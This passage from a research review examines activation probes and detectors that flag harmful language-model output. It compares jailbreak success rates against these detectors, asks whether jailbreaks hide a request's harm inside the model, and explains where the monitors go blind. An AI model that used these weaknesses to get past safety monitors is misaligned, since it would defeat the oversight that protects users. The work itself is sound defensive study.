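The constant $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The factor $\beta$ is close to 0 while the scores are similar, so every token counts about equally. As the scores spread out, $\beta$ rises to at most 1 and training concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. In a harmful answer, these are the tokens that already look most harmful, so the introduction has little effect. In a harmless answer, they are the worst false alarms.

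### The harmfulness probes of 2024

Zou and colleagues trained their probes on the same two sets of text as the circuit breakers. Neither set contained any of the attacks in the test. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Both read every token of the answer, at layer 16 of Mistral-7B and at the last layer of Llama-3-8B. If the probe's score for any token crossed the threshold, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a refusal.

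The thresholds were chosen so that the system refused about as many ordinary chats as the model with circuit breakers did, 3.6% on Mistral and 6.2% on Llama. The table gives attack success rates.

| Setting | Mistral, no probe | Linear | Neural | Llama, no probe | Linear | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
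| Automated search for rewordings | 85.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 17.4% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Optimised string of tokens | 88.7% | 18.0% | 14.6% | 44.5% | 11.6% | 9.1% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 16.3% | 13.0% | 80.4% | 16.8% | 12.2% |
| Average | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

The linear probe stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks on each model, though none of them were in its training data. This is good evidence for premise 4, at least when attackers are not trying to beat the probe. The neural probe did only a little better, so the linear probe could detect most of what either probe could at those layers.

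On Mistral, the linear probe stopped 90% of the successful human-written jailbreaks but only 71% of the harmful answers to plain requests. On Llama, the figures were 80% and 47%. Disguise probably doesn't explain the misses, since the probe did worse on requests that had none. Perhaps the plain requests that a safety-trained model answers are borderline cases, which the probe also has trouble with.

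Circuit breakers still did better at similar refusal rates, with averages of 11.2% on Mistral and 3.1% on Llama. Both methods learned from the same texts, but circuit-breaker training adjusts many layers of the model, while a probe reads one layer of a fixed model. The gap therefore doesn't show that the activations contained no sign of harm in the harmful answers the probes missed.

These attackers did not know about the probe. Two of the attacks used the model's gradients to make it comply, not to evade the probe. Zou and colleagues say that attackers can easily thwart probes in general, and they attribute these results to monitoring the whole answer. That explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the probes with one that reads only part of the answer.

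### What the newer detectors learned from

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SIREN that combines activations from many layers. They trained a linear probe on each layer with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, kept the activation components with the largest weights, and fed them to a small neural network. SIREN averages activations over the whole text before classifying it.

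Its average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of harmful texts caught, was between 85.6 and 86.7 out of 100, depending on the model. Guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify text, scored between 70.7 and 83.4. On Qwen3-4B, the best single layer scored only about 79. That layer was in the middle of the network and scored higher than the last layer, so the results Zou and colleagues got from probes at Llama's last layer may understate what a probe can read.

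*AERIC* (2026) concerns harm that no single phrase gives away, such as bad medical advice in a supportive tone. Its monitor adds up three linear scores at each token and smooths the result with the moving average above:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

The first score, $f_t$, predicts whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. The second, $c_t$, measures signs of a safe or calming answer and counts against an alarm. The third, $r_t$, measures how far the activation has moved, relative to a summary of the prompt, in a direction typical of unsafe answers. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the three scores.

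Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, did not train a classifier at all. They recorded activations on harmless and harmful instructions, compressed them to 64 numbers, and described each group by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For a compressed activation $z$, the distance to a group is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

which counts a step as longer if the group varies little in that direction. The score at each token is the distance to the harmless group minus the distance to the harmful one. TrajGuard averages this over eight layers and a window of eight tokens, then applies a moving average. After three high values in a row it pauses the answer and asks the model itself to judge the text so far.

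| Detector | Source of its idea of harm | Attack types kept out of training | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness probes (Zou and colleagues) | Harmful answers and harmless conversations | All of those tested | 1.6 and 4.0 points more refusals of ordinary chats |
| SIREN (Jiao and colleagues) | 236,528 prompts and answers from seven public safety datasets | None; one new benchmark, of reasoning text | No rate given |
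| *AERIC* | 1,024 examples that mark where harm begins, 2,048 safe and unsafe answers, and extra safe advice | No jailbreaks in the tests | At most 10% on calibration data; no rate for the test sets |
| TrajGuard (Liu and colleagues) | 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions, no answers | No explicit test on whole families; layer choice used jailbreaks with other templates | 1.5 points on XSTest and none on everyday instructions; 18.4% without the text check |

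SIREN shows that ordinary language models carry a good deal of readable information about harm, even without training as guard models. Its results provide little evidence about new jailbreaks, because the tests never held out one type of attack and the answers in its datasets may not be ones the model would write under attack. Most of those answers came from other models, but that alone would not matter, since a model that reads an answer passes through the same states as if it had written it in the same context.

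*AERIC* tests its monitor on a new kind of harm rather than a new disguise. Using only the first score, which the monitor learned from openly harmful text, AUROC was 0.68 on unsafe dialogue and 0.69 on harmful advice. Using all three scores raised these to 0.71 and 0.86 on Qwen3-8B. Much of the gain on advice came from recognising safe answers, so the detector of overt harm needed the other scores to carry over to subtler harm.

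Of the three, TrajGuard offers the strongest evidence that detection can carry over to different attacks. Liu and colleagues tested it against 12 attacks on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the average attack success rate fell from 52–75% to 2–10%. The system stops an answer only if the activation alarm goes off and the model then judges the text unsafe, so the alarm must have gone off for every answer it stopped.

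The activation alarm probably went off for more harmful answers than the original system blocked. When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a guard model trained on examples of two difficult attacks, nested fiction and requests in code, the success rates of both attacks fell on all four models. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate of nested fiction fell from 16% to 0%. The alarm had not changed, so it must have already flagged the answers that the new judge blocked, and the original judge had let them through.

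The alarm was much less accurate on harmless answers. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that only 0.5% of scores on harmless validation text would exceed it, yet without the judge the false-positive rate on test questions rose by 18.4 points. On XSTest, whose questions only sound harmful, the alarm triggered the judge 0.47 times per question, compared with 0.06 on everyday instructions. This is not surprising, because the two reference groups differ in subject as well as in harm. Such a signal can still work under many disguises because they leave the subject unchanged, but it supports premise 4 only if one accepts the false alarms or adds a second check.

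Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) also covers the method, but Mitra announced in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported.

### Finished answers and unfinished ones

A detector can judge finished answers well but be poor at identifying when an answer turns harmful. Most safety datasets don't test these abilities separately, because their harmful answers tend to be harmful almost from the first sentence. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, a classifier can score well on these datasets by reacting to the harmful request or to a few early words.

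To separate the two, the Ant Group team built a benchmark in which harmful requests are sometimes refused, and harmful passages sometimes follow a long harmless introduction. A language model read each answer sentence by sentence and marked the point where the text so far became unsafe. The team checked 210 examples by hand. They then trained four versions of a probe on the same model and data, and computed AUROC in two ways. The first compares whole answers by their highest token score. The second compares individual tokens, so it penalises a probe that gives high scores to the harmless introduction.

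| Training method | AUROC, whole answers | AUROC, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token weighted equally | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Reproduction of Anthropic's method | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Reproduction of Kelp, a method from Alibaba | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |

These are averages over the new benchmark, a larger version of it, and an older dataset. Kelp was the best of the four at judging whole answers and the worst at finding the harmful part. SingProbe's false-positive rate on answers to ordinary questions about maths, code and general knowledge was at most 0.04% on average, but few of those questions are about anything close to a dangerous subject.

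The early-warning test in *AERIC* shows how easily detecting harmful content in an answer can be confused with detecting a harmful request. The monitor read answers to openly harmful requests that the models had been instructed not to refuse. Within 64 tokens, it flagged 64% of the HarmBench prompts on Qwen3-8B and 47% on a Gemma model, and 68% and 74%, respectively, on a second set of requests. But on Qwen it had already flagged 57.5% of the HarmBench prompts within the first eight tokens, when an answer has barely begun. Most of these early alarms were probably responses to the request, which the activations still carry, or to the model's willingness to comply. Such alarms are useful in practice, but they are not evidence that writing the harmful details produces a signal, and they may not work for disguised requests.

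Checking throughout an answer can also be more accurate than checking only at the end. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, used the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. At various points in an answer, they appended the beginning of a disclaimer and measured how likely the model was to complete it by describing the text as illegal and unethical. On Qwen2.5-7B, readings for harmful and harmless answers overlapped considerably at the end, but taking the strongest reading from anywhere in each answer separated them much better. In an example with one jailbreak, the signal was clearest just after the harmful content and then faded.

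This result also bears on whether the model uses the information, because the harmful text changed what the model was likely to write next when someone prompted it for a disclaimer. Without that prompt, the model usually continued the harmful answer.

### How much text comes before the alarm

A response-stage detector needs some of the answer before it can judge it, so the model may already have written something harmful by the time the detector flags it. For most attacks, TrajGuard stopped the answer after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, or roughly 15 to 25 words, which is often still the introduction. Attacks using nested fiction took about 86 tokens to stop, enough for the first steps of a set of instructions. Liu and colleagues also capped answers at around 128 tokens, so they did not test answers that turn harmful after several pages.

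Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms and lets more through. On Vicuna-7B, Liu and colleagues varied the number of high scores in a row that TrajGuard required before calling the judge:

| High scores required | Attack success | Added false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 10% | 0.8 points |

Studies also define early detection differently. Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN on growing portions of reasoning text and, following an existing benchmark, called detection "timely" if it came by the end of the passage annotators had marked as unsafe. By the end of that passage, someone reading the text as it appeared would have seen all of it. They also reported results for delays of up to 256 further tokens.

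A service can keep harmful text from the user by holding back the most recent tokens until the detector has read further. The user then waits longer for each word, and a delay of 30 tokens would not have been enough for the nested-fiction attack. Holding back the entire answer solves the problem but gives up the advantage of stopping early. For harm that fits into one sentence, such as the name of a missing ingredient, holding back recent tokens may be no different from holding back the entire answer.

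## Whether a jailbreak hides the request's harm from the model

A response-stage detector starts reading after the jailbreak has worked, when the model has begun to answer instead of refusing. The disguise may have led the model to represent the request as harmless, or the model may have represented the harm and answered anyway. The difference matters to the necessity argument because a model that represented the request as harmless might also represent its own answer as harmless, leaving the detector without the signal it needs.

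Researchers have found evidence both that jailbreaks hide a request's harm from the model and that they don't. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers measure harm and refusal inside a model, since the two are easy to confuse.

### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Deleting this direction at every layer and token made chat models answer many of the 100 harmful requests tested, nearly all of which they normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. So the models use this direction when they refuse.

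It is less clear what the direction represents, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so a difference of means can't separate harm from refusal. Later researchers often used the direction as a measure of harm anyway. There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of refusals, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and found that they pointed different ways. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones.

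### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Distinguishing harm from refusal requires cases where only one of them is present. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that models answer and harmless requests that they refuse. None of these requests contained a jailbreak.

Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, so a few marker tokens usually stand between the last word of the request and the model's answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these markers were missing, which suggested that refusal takes shape there. They therefore compared activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. At each position they formed one group from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it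 answered. They then scored the mistakes by which group they resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the centre of a group. At the last token of the request, the mistakes sorted by harm, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled the other harmful ones. At the last token of the prompt, they sorted by what the model did. Of all the positions that Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried, only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

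They raise an objection to this themselves. The activations at the end of the prompt may also represent harm, and the model may have misjudged the harm by that point, which would explain its wrong behaviour equally well. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering, in which they added a direction to the activations and observed what the model did.

They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. On Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Chua and colleagues found a similar separation in five model families. But adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two.

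Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore changed the question. After each request they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word of refusal. Their examples came out as follows:

| Request | No steering | Steering with harmfulness direction | Adding refusal direction |
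|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction passes this test convincingly. Adding it turned "No" into "Certainly", the opposite of what a mere push towards refusing would do.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm largely intact, because the answer about the cake stayed at "No", but the test can't show this. "No" is a word of refusal, so a direction that promotes such words would produce it whatever the model judged about the cake. With the bomb, the same direction changed the answer to "No", which taken literally would mean that the model now considers a bomb harmless. The test does show that the two directions have different effects. In an online discussion of the work, a co-author suggested that the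 refusal direction may elicit refusal words rather than a true decision to decline.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the refusal reading fell overall under jailbreaks, while the harm reading stayed high for some attacks. On Qwen2, a classifier based on the two groups still labelled as harmful 75% of the persuasion prompts that the model had failed to refuse. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also left the harm reading largely unchanged. These results support the view that, for at least some attacks, the model represents the harm and answers anyway. They also found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of harm than the refusal direction did, which may help explain why circuit breakers trained on one category did not always protect well against others.

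### Evidence that the signal falls

An earlier experiment found that Vicuna, an open chat model, could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions while a jailbreak was working, but it covered only two types of attack. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful questions on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Its analysis of harm included only jailbreaks that had succeeded.

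Their measure of harm controls for subject matter better than most. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with the same sentence structure and most of the same words, and took the difference between the average activations of the two versions as the harm direction. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at the marker that ends the instruction, with and without a jailbreak.

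Successful jailbreaks lowered this signal in most of the models. The drop was largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT 7B. The most effective types of jailbreak did not produce the largest drops, as they should have if lowering the signal were what makes a jailbreak work. Hiding the question among several creative-writing tasks produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B and 30% on Qwen. Asking the model to play an evil character succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen with a fairly small drop. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the signal may not be the only way to jailbreak a model, and they describe their evidence as correlational. The published 2026 version keeps the main finding that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm.

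Keeping only the successes makes the comparison between types harder to interpret. If a type succeeds a third of the time, only that third is counted, and those could be the attempts that lowered the signal most. Comparing successes and failures within each type would show more directly whether the drop matters to success.

Ball and colleagues also measured how each type of jailbreak shifts the activations relative to the plain question. The shifts were partly similar, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and subtracting the shift for one type also stopped most attacks of other types. On attacks that had all succeeded before, subtracting any of the shifts they tried lowered the average success rate to 14% or less, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57–71%. So different types of jailbreak change the activations in a common way. But each shift mostly compares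 prompts that the model answers with prompts that it refuses, so the common part could be a tendency to comply and need not concern harm.

The same ambiguity affects *JailbreakScope*, in which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on five models. They trained probes on harmful and safe prompts and found that jailbreaks move activations towards the safe side. The attacks also strengthened components that promote agreement and weakened those that promote refusal, and these changes correlated strongly with this shift. To find those components, they looked up the vocabulary words closest to the probe's direction and used words of agreement at one end and words of refusal at the other. A probe whose direction lines up with such words may be tracking the coming refusal as much as the harm in the request, so its signal may fall simply because the model is about to comply.

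### Evidence that the signal persists

Yin and colleagues found that attacks suppress some attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention step, and leave others active. In the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, 118 of 416 heads responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Under successful attacks, 80 of these responded about as before, 21 more weakly and 17 more strongly. In the early and middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the corresponding figures were 43, 20 and 19.

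Llama-3 and Llama-2 normally refuse almost all plain harmful requests. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of the weakened heads, Llama-3 complied with 95% of the requests and Llama-2 with 82%. Suppressing about 20 random heads produced compliance rates of only 4% and 10%. Suppressing a small part of the network can therefore stop most refusals, even though most of the heads that respond to harm are elsewhere.

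This is good evidence that a jailbreak needn't remove every sign of harm, but the surviving signal is weaker than it first appears. On Llama-2, the average size of the middle-layer responses fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack, or 56% of the original. On Llama-3 it fell to 72%. The average also ignores the direction of each response, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes towards it. The heads that responded more strongly under attack were reacting to the attack's own wording. They responded to the words of the harmful request about as much as the weakened heads did. Some of the surviving signal may therefore be a reaction to the jailbreak rather than a representation of the request's harm, though it might still be useful to a detector.

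The signal can also survive in only some layers. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, trained a small neural probe on each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, using several Llama and Qwen models. They tested the probes on more than a dozen disguises, including role-play and fictional framing. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when the framing came before the request, the probes still detected harm in the early layers but did much worse in the deep ones. When the framing came after the request, detection dropped most in the middle layers. On Qwen3-4B, when the request followed a fictional introduction, probes in the early layers detected the harm well, but those in the last layers largely missed it.

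Liu, He and colleagues interpret the late failures as the model detecting harm and then overriding that detection. They also compared activations on disguised and original requests in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For disguises such as role-play, the cosine similarity between the two stayed at about 0.7–0.8 through the early and middle layers, then dropped below 0.6 after layer 25. An override would produce this pattern, but the last layers also prepare the next word, so their activations should differ whenever the model is about to begin a different reply.

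The probes' harmful training examples were 1,000 sexual prompts, and their harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home with a matching structure. They may therefore have learned to recognise sexual content rather than harm in general. If so, their success on disguised prompts would show only that they can still detect the sexual content.

### Role-play, read at the request and where the answer begins

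The best evidence on how these results fit together is *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), which measured one attack at two positions. The researchers wrote four role-play frames and applied them to requests from two safety benchmarks. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, which makes it less likely that they were measuring topic instead of harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, role-play cut refusal rates from 41–99% to 0–10%.

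They averaged activations over the words of the request, and separately over the markers that introduce the model's answer. At each position, let $r$ be the difference between the harmful and harmless averages for plain requests, and $\delta$ the same difference for requests inside the role-play. The score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}\cos(\delta, r)$$

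A score of 1 means the harm signal is as strong as in the plain request, and 0 means none of the signal remains along the original direction. The second form shows that the score can fall because the difference has shrunk or because its direction has changed.

When role-play removed the refusal, the score in the late layers of three models was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused despite the role-play, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26–0.30. So a weaker signal at the start of the answer went with a successful attack, unlike in Ball and colleagues' comparison of attack types.

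On every model except Gemma, the plain prompts also had a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which could have affected the scores. But Gemma showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer. By the start of the answer, the difference had shrunk to a quarter of its original length, compared with 95% at the request. The formula then gives a cosine of a little under 0.5, so the difference had also turned well away from its original direction.

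The representation of harm persists at the request partly because of word order. Attention runs only backwards, so text after a request cannot change the activations at the request. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts of their role-play frames separately, including task instructions placed after the request. Adding these instructions when the fictional scenario was already there raised harmful compliance by an average of 53.7 percentage points. The activations at the request must have been the same with and without them, so an attack can turn refusal into compliance without changing how the model represents the request at that point. This conclusion doesn't depend on which direction is used to measure harm.

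A high probe score at the request shows less robustness than it seems to, because only the text before the request could have weakened the signal there. That text removed about a fifth to a quarter of the signal. The model can still use the request's activations as it writes, though a simple probe applied to the answer may not detect the signal.

Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the models' behavior by editing the activations where the answer begins. Adding back the difference that role-play had removed restored refusal in up to 100% of cases. Removing the corresponding part of the activation from plain harmful requests stopped the model from refusing up to 96.8% of them. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the settings and measured the effects on the same requests they had used to find the directions they added or removed.

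A related edit reversed the average effect of adding the fictional scenario. It also made models refuse more harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. Role-play therefore seems to change the model's general readiness to refuse at the start of the answer, and not only its judgement that this request is harmful.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in where they read the signal, how they define it and which attacks they count.

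| Study | Where they read | What defines the signal | Attacks included | Signal under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Huang and colleagues | Last token of the request, and of the prompt | Refused harmful against answered harmless requests | Successful jailbreaks in the 75% figure | Harm stays high for some attacks; refusal falls |
| Ball and colleagues | Marker closing the instruction | Harmful questions against harmless rewrites | Successes only | Lower in most models |
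| Yin and colleagues | End of the prompt, by attention head | Refusal direction | Successes only | 56% and 72% of former size in middle layers |
| Liu, He and colleagues | Last token of the prompt, by layer | Sexual prompts against home scenes | Disguises meant to succeed | Strong in some layers, weak in others |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Words of the request, and start of the answer | Matched harmful and harmless requests | Cases where refusal disappeared | 75–80% at the request, 9–14% at the start of the answer |

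Token position probably explains most of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues measured harm at a marker that follows the request, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The drop in harm that Ball and colleagues measured may therefore be partly a drop in refusal. To address this, they repeated the analysis with a harm direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The drops became smaller in every model except MPT 7B, as expected if the marker mixes harm with refusal, but they didn't disappear. Some jailbreaks may therefore weaken the model's representation of harm as well as suppress refusal.

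Attacks are hard to compare at the last token of a prompt, because text added after a request changes which token comes last. The activation there would change even if the model's representation of the harm did not. Liu, He and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, framing before the request moved the last-token activation by an average cosine distance of 0.09, and framing after it by 0.47. They interpret the larger movement as a sign that such attacks disrupt the model's representations, but it may partly reflect the new final token.

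It also matters whether the attacks worked. Every attack in Yin and colleagues' small sample succeeded. Chowdhury and colleagues included only attacks that stopped the model from refusing, but some of the resulting answers were not harmful. Liu, He and colleagues took harmful requests that the model refuses and disguised them to try to get an answer. We learn little from a failed disguise about how a model can recognise harm and still comply, so their results are weaker evidence on that point than on how the signal varies by layer.

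Whether a jailbreak hides harm from the model may depend mostly on how it changes the request. Prefilling the answer leaves the request intact, and in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) a linear probe detected harm about as strongly in requests the model answered because of this attack as in requests it refused. Role-play also leaves the request visible, and most of the harm signal remains. Rewording the request or turning it into code replaces the words that would have produced the signal, so these results give less reason to expect the signal to survive. Detectors that read only the prompt do miss many disguised requests.

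## Prompt detectors that miss disguised requests

A detector that reads the prompt can stop a harmful request before the model starts to answer. Many such detectors read only the activation at the prompt's last token, because attention should have gathered information from the whole prompt there. They catch nearly all plain harmful requests but miss many of the same requests in disguise. Either the disguise removes the sign of harm from the activations, or the sign is still there and the detector doesn't read it.

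### The same requests, plain and disguised

*SafeSwitch* (2025) proposed a safety system with two probes, one that estimates whether a request is harmful and another that estimates whether the model will comply. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) studied the first kind of probe on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each probe compresses the activation at the last prompt token to 64 numbers and uses them to classify the request. In such a system, the refusal step runs only if the first probe flags the request, so a harmful request that the probe misses skips that step.

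The probes were trained only on plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda then tested them on new harmful requests from SorryBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, and on 900 disguised prompts made by putting those requests inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench. These jailbreaks are natural in the sense that nobody chose the templates to defeat these probes.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
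|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught 96–100% of the plain requests in two other collections, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain their failures. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already raised many false alarms on XSTest. A larger probe didn't solve the problem either. When Doda increased the 64 numbers to 1,024, detection of disguised requests rose to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell to 55.7% on OLMo3.

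### A high score at the request, a low one at the end

Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the prompts they had missed. Of the 696 missed prompts, 279 contained the original request word for word inside the template. In all 279, the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere in the request. The highest score in the request averaged 0.95 to 1.00, depending on the model, while the score at the last token averaged 0.12 to 0.17. On plain harmful requests, the score at the last token was still about 0.9 or higher.

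It seems that the model represented the harm as it read the request, and that the text after the request then moved the last activation to a region the probe doesn't classify as harmful. This would fit the role-play experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, where most of the harm signal remained at the request and little was at the start of the answer.

However, the high scores are weak evidence on their own. Doda tried a detector that flags a prompt if any token scores above the threshold. It caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest question. On Llama, the harmless questions' highest scores averaged 0.998 and their final scores averaged 0.229. The missed jailbreaks showed almost the same pattern, averaging 0.998 at the request and 0.174 at the end.

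Part of the explanation may be that a token can't attend to the tokens after it. XSTest includes questions like how to kill a Python process, and the activation at "kill" can't reflect the later words that make the question harmless. The probe was also trained only on last tokens, so its scores at other positions may not mean much.

Doda excluded the other 417 missed prompts from this analysis, including any in which the template had changed the request's wording. The signal is most likely to have weakened in those cases, so the result for the 279 may not extend to them.

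### Reading the prompt as a sequence

A better way to use the earlier tokens is to look at how the activations develop over the whole message. Doda compressed the activation at each token to 64 numbers, keeping the directions in which activations vary most, and fitted two hidden Markov models to the resulting sequences. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a process that moves between a few states (here two), each with its own typical values. One model learned from plain harmful requests and the other from plain harmless ones. For a prompt with compressed activations $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the score is

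$$s = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

If a prompt of 50 tokens has a log-probability of −6,000 under the harmful model and −6,100 under the harmless one, its score is 100/50 = 2, so it resembles the harmful requests more than the harmless ones. Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, keeps prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda chose the alarm threshold using only the plain training requests.

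| Model | Disguised requests caught | Last-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 (94.4%) | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 (89.8%) | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 (94.5%) | 6.0% |

This trajectory model caught more jailbreaks than the last-token probe and raised fewer false alarms, although both were trained on the same set of plain requests. So the activations over the prompt contained information that distinguishes most of the jailbreaks the probe missed from harmless questions.

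Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the trajectory model may have been reacting to the template rather than to harm. Jailbreak templates tend to be long and full of talk about rules and characters, while XSTest questions are short and plain. Among prompts of the same kind, the score correlated at most moderately with length, but length could still affect the comparison between long jailbreaks and short questions. Doda presents the model as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for use, and leaves tests that control for length to future work.

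### Probe-visible energy

To explain why the last-token probes missed so much, Doda measured how much of the difference between two groups of prompts a probe can read at all. The first layer of the probe multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$. Any part of the activation at right angles to every row of $W$ disappears in that step and can't affect the score. Let $\Pi_W$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the rows. The probe-visible energy of a direction $d$ is

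$$E_W(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_W d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

It is 1 if the probe can read the whole difference and 0 if it can read none of it.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, and the probe raises an alarm if $x$ is above 2. Then $W = (1, 0)$, and the projection of $(x, y)$ is $(x, 0)$.

| Group of prompts | Average activation | Difference from plain harmless | Energy | Alarm |
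|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | $(0, 0)$ | | | No |
| Plain harmful | $(4, 3)$ | $(4, 3)$ | 16/25 = 0.64 | Yes |
| Disguised harmful | $(1, 7)$ | $(1, 7)$ | 1/50 = 0.02 | No |

The disguised requests are farther from the harmless ones (a distance of 7.1) than the plain harmful requests are (5). But nearly all of the disguised requests' distance is along the second axis, which the probe ignores. A probe that also used the second axis would detect them easily.

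The table doesn't include harmless requests in the same disguise, and we would need their average to know whether that second probe would be detecting harm. If their average is $(0, 7)$, the second number measures only the disguise, and the probe would flag all of them. If their average is $(0, 2)$, the second number also carries information about harm.

In the real models, the difference between plain harmful and plain harmless requests had an energy of 9.0% on Llama, 12.3% on Mistral and 12.6% on OLMo3. For the difference between missed jailbreaks and plain harmless requests, the figures were 3.5%, 2.4% and 3.2%. A random direction in Llama would have an energy of about 1.6%, because the probe keeps 64 combinations of an activation's 4,096 numbers. Llama's energy was nearly six times that level for the plain difference, but only about twice that level for missed jailbreaks. The 64 directions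 used by the trajectory model contained much more of the difference for missed jailbreaks, between 11.5% and 33.7%.

Two features of the comparison limit what the low figures can show. The missed jailbreaks are the ones that the probe scored as harmless, so they were bound to lie close to harmless requests along whatever the probe relies on. The comparison is also between disguised harmful requests and plain harmless ones, so the difference includes the template as well as the harm. Low energy does show that the disguised prompts differ from plain harmless ones mostly in ways the probe cannot detect, but it doesn't show that those differences have to do with harm.

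### Probes that learned the style of a dataset

Probes can also fail on new requests that are not disguised. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new examples from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% on plain harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in the training data. Accuracy on a new collection of harmless instructions fell much less, to 79–95%, so the probes mostly erred by classifying unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless.

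Wang and colleagues used several controls to find out what the probes had learned:

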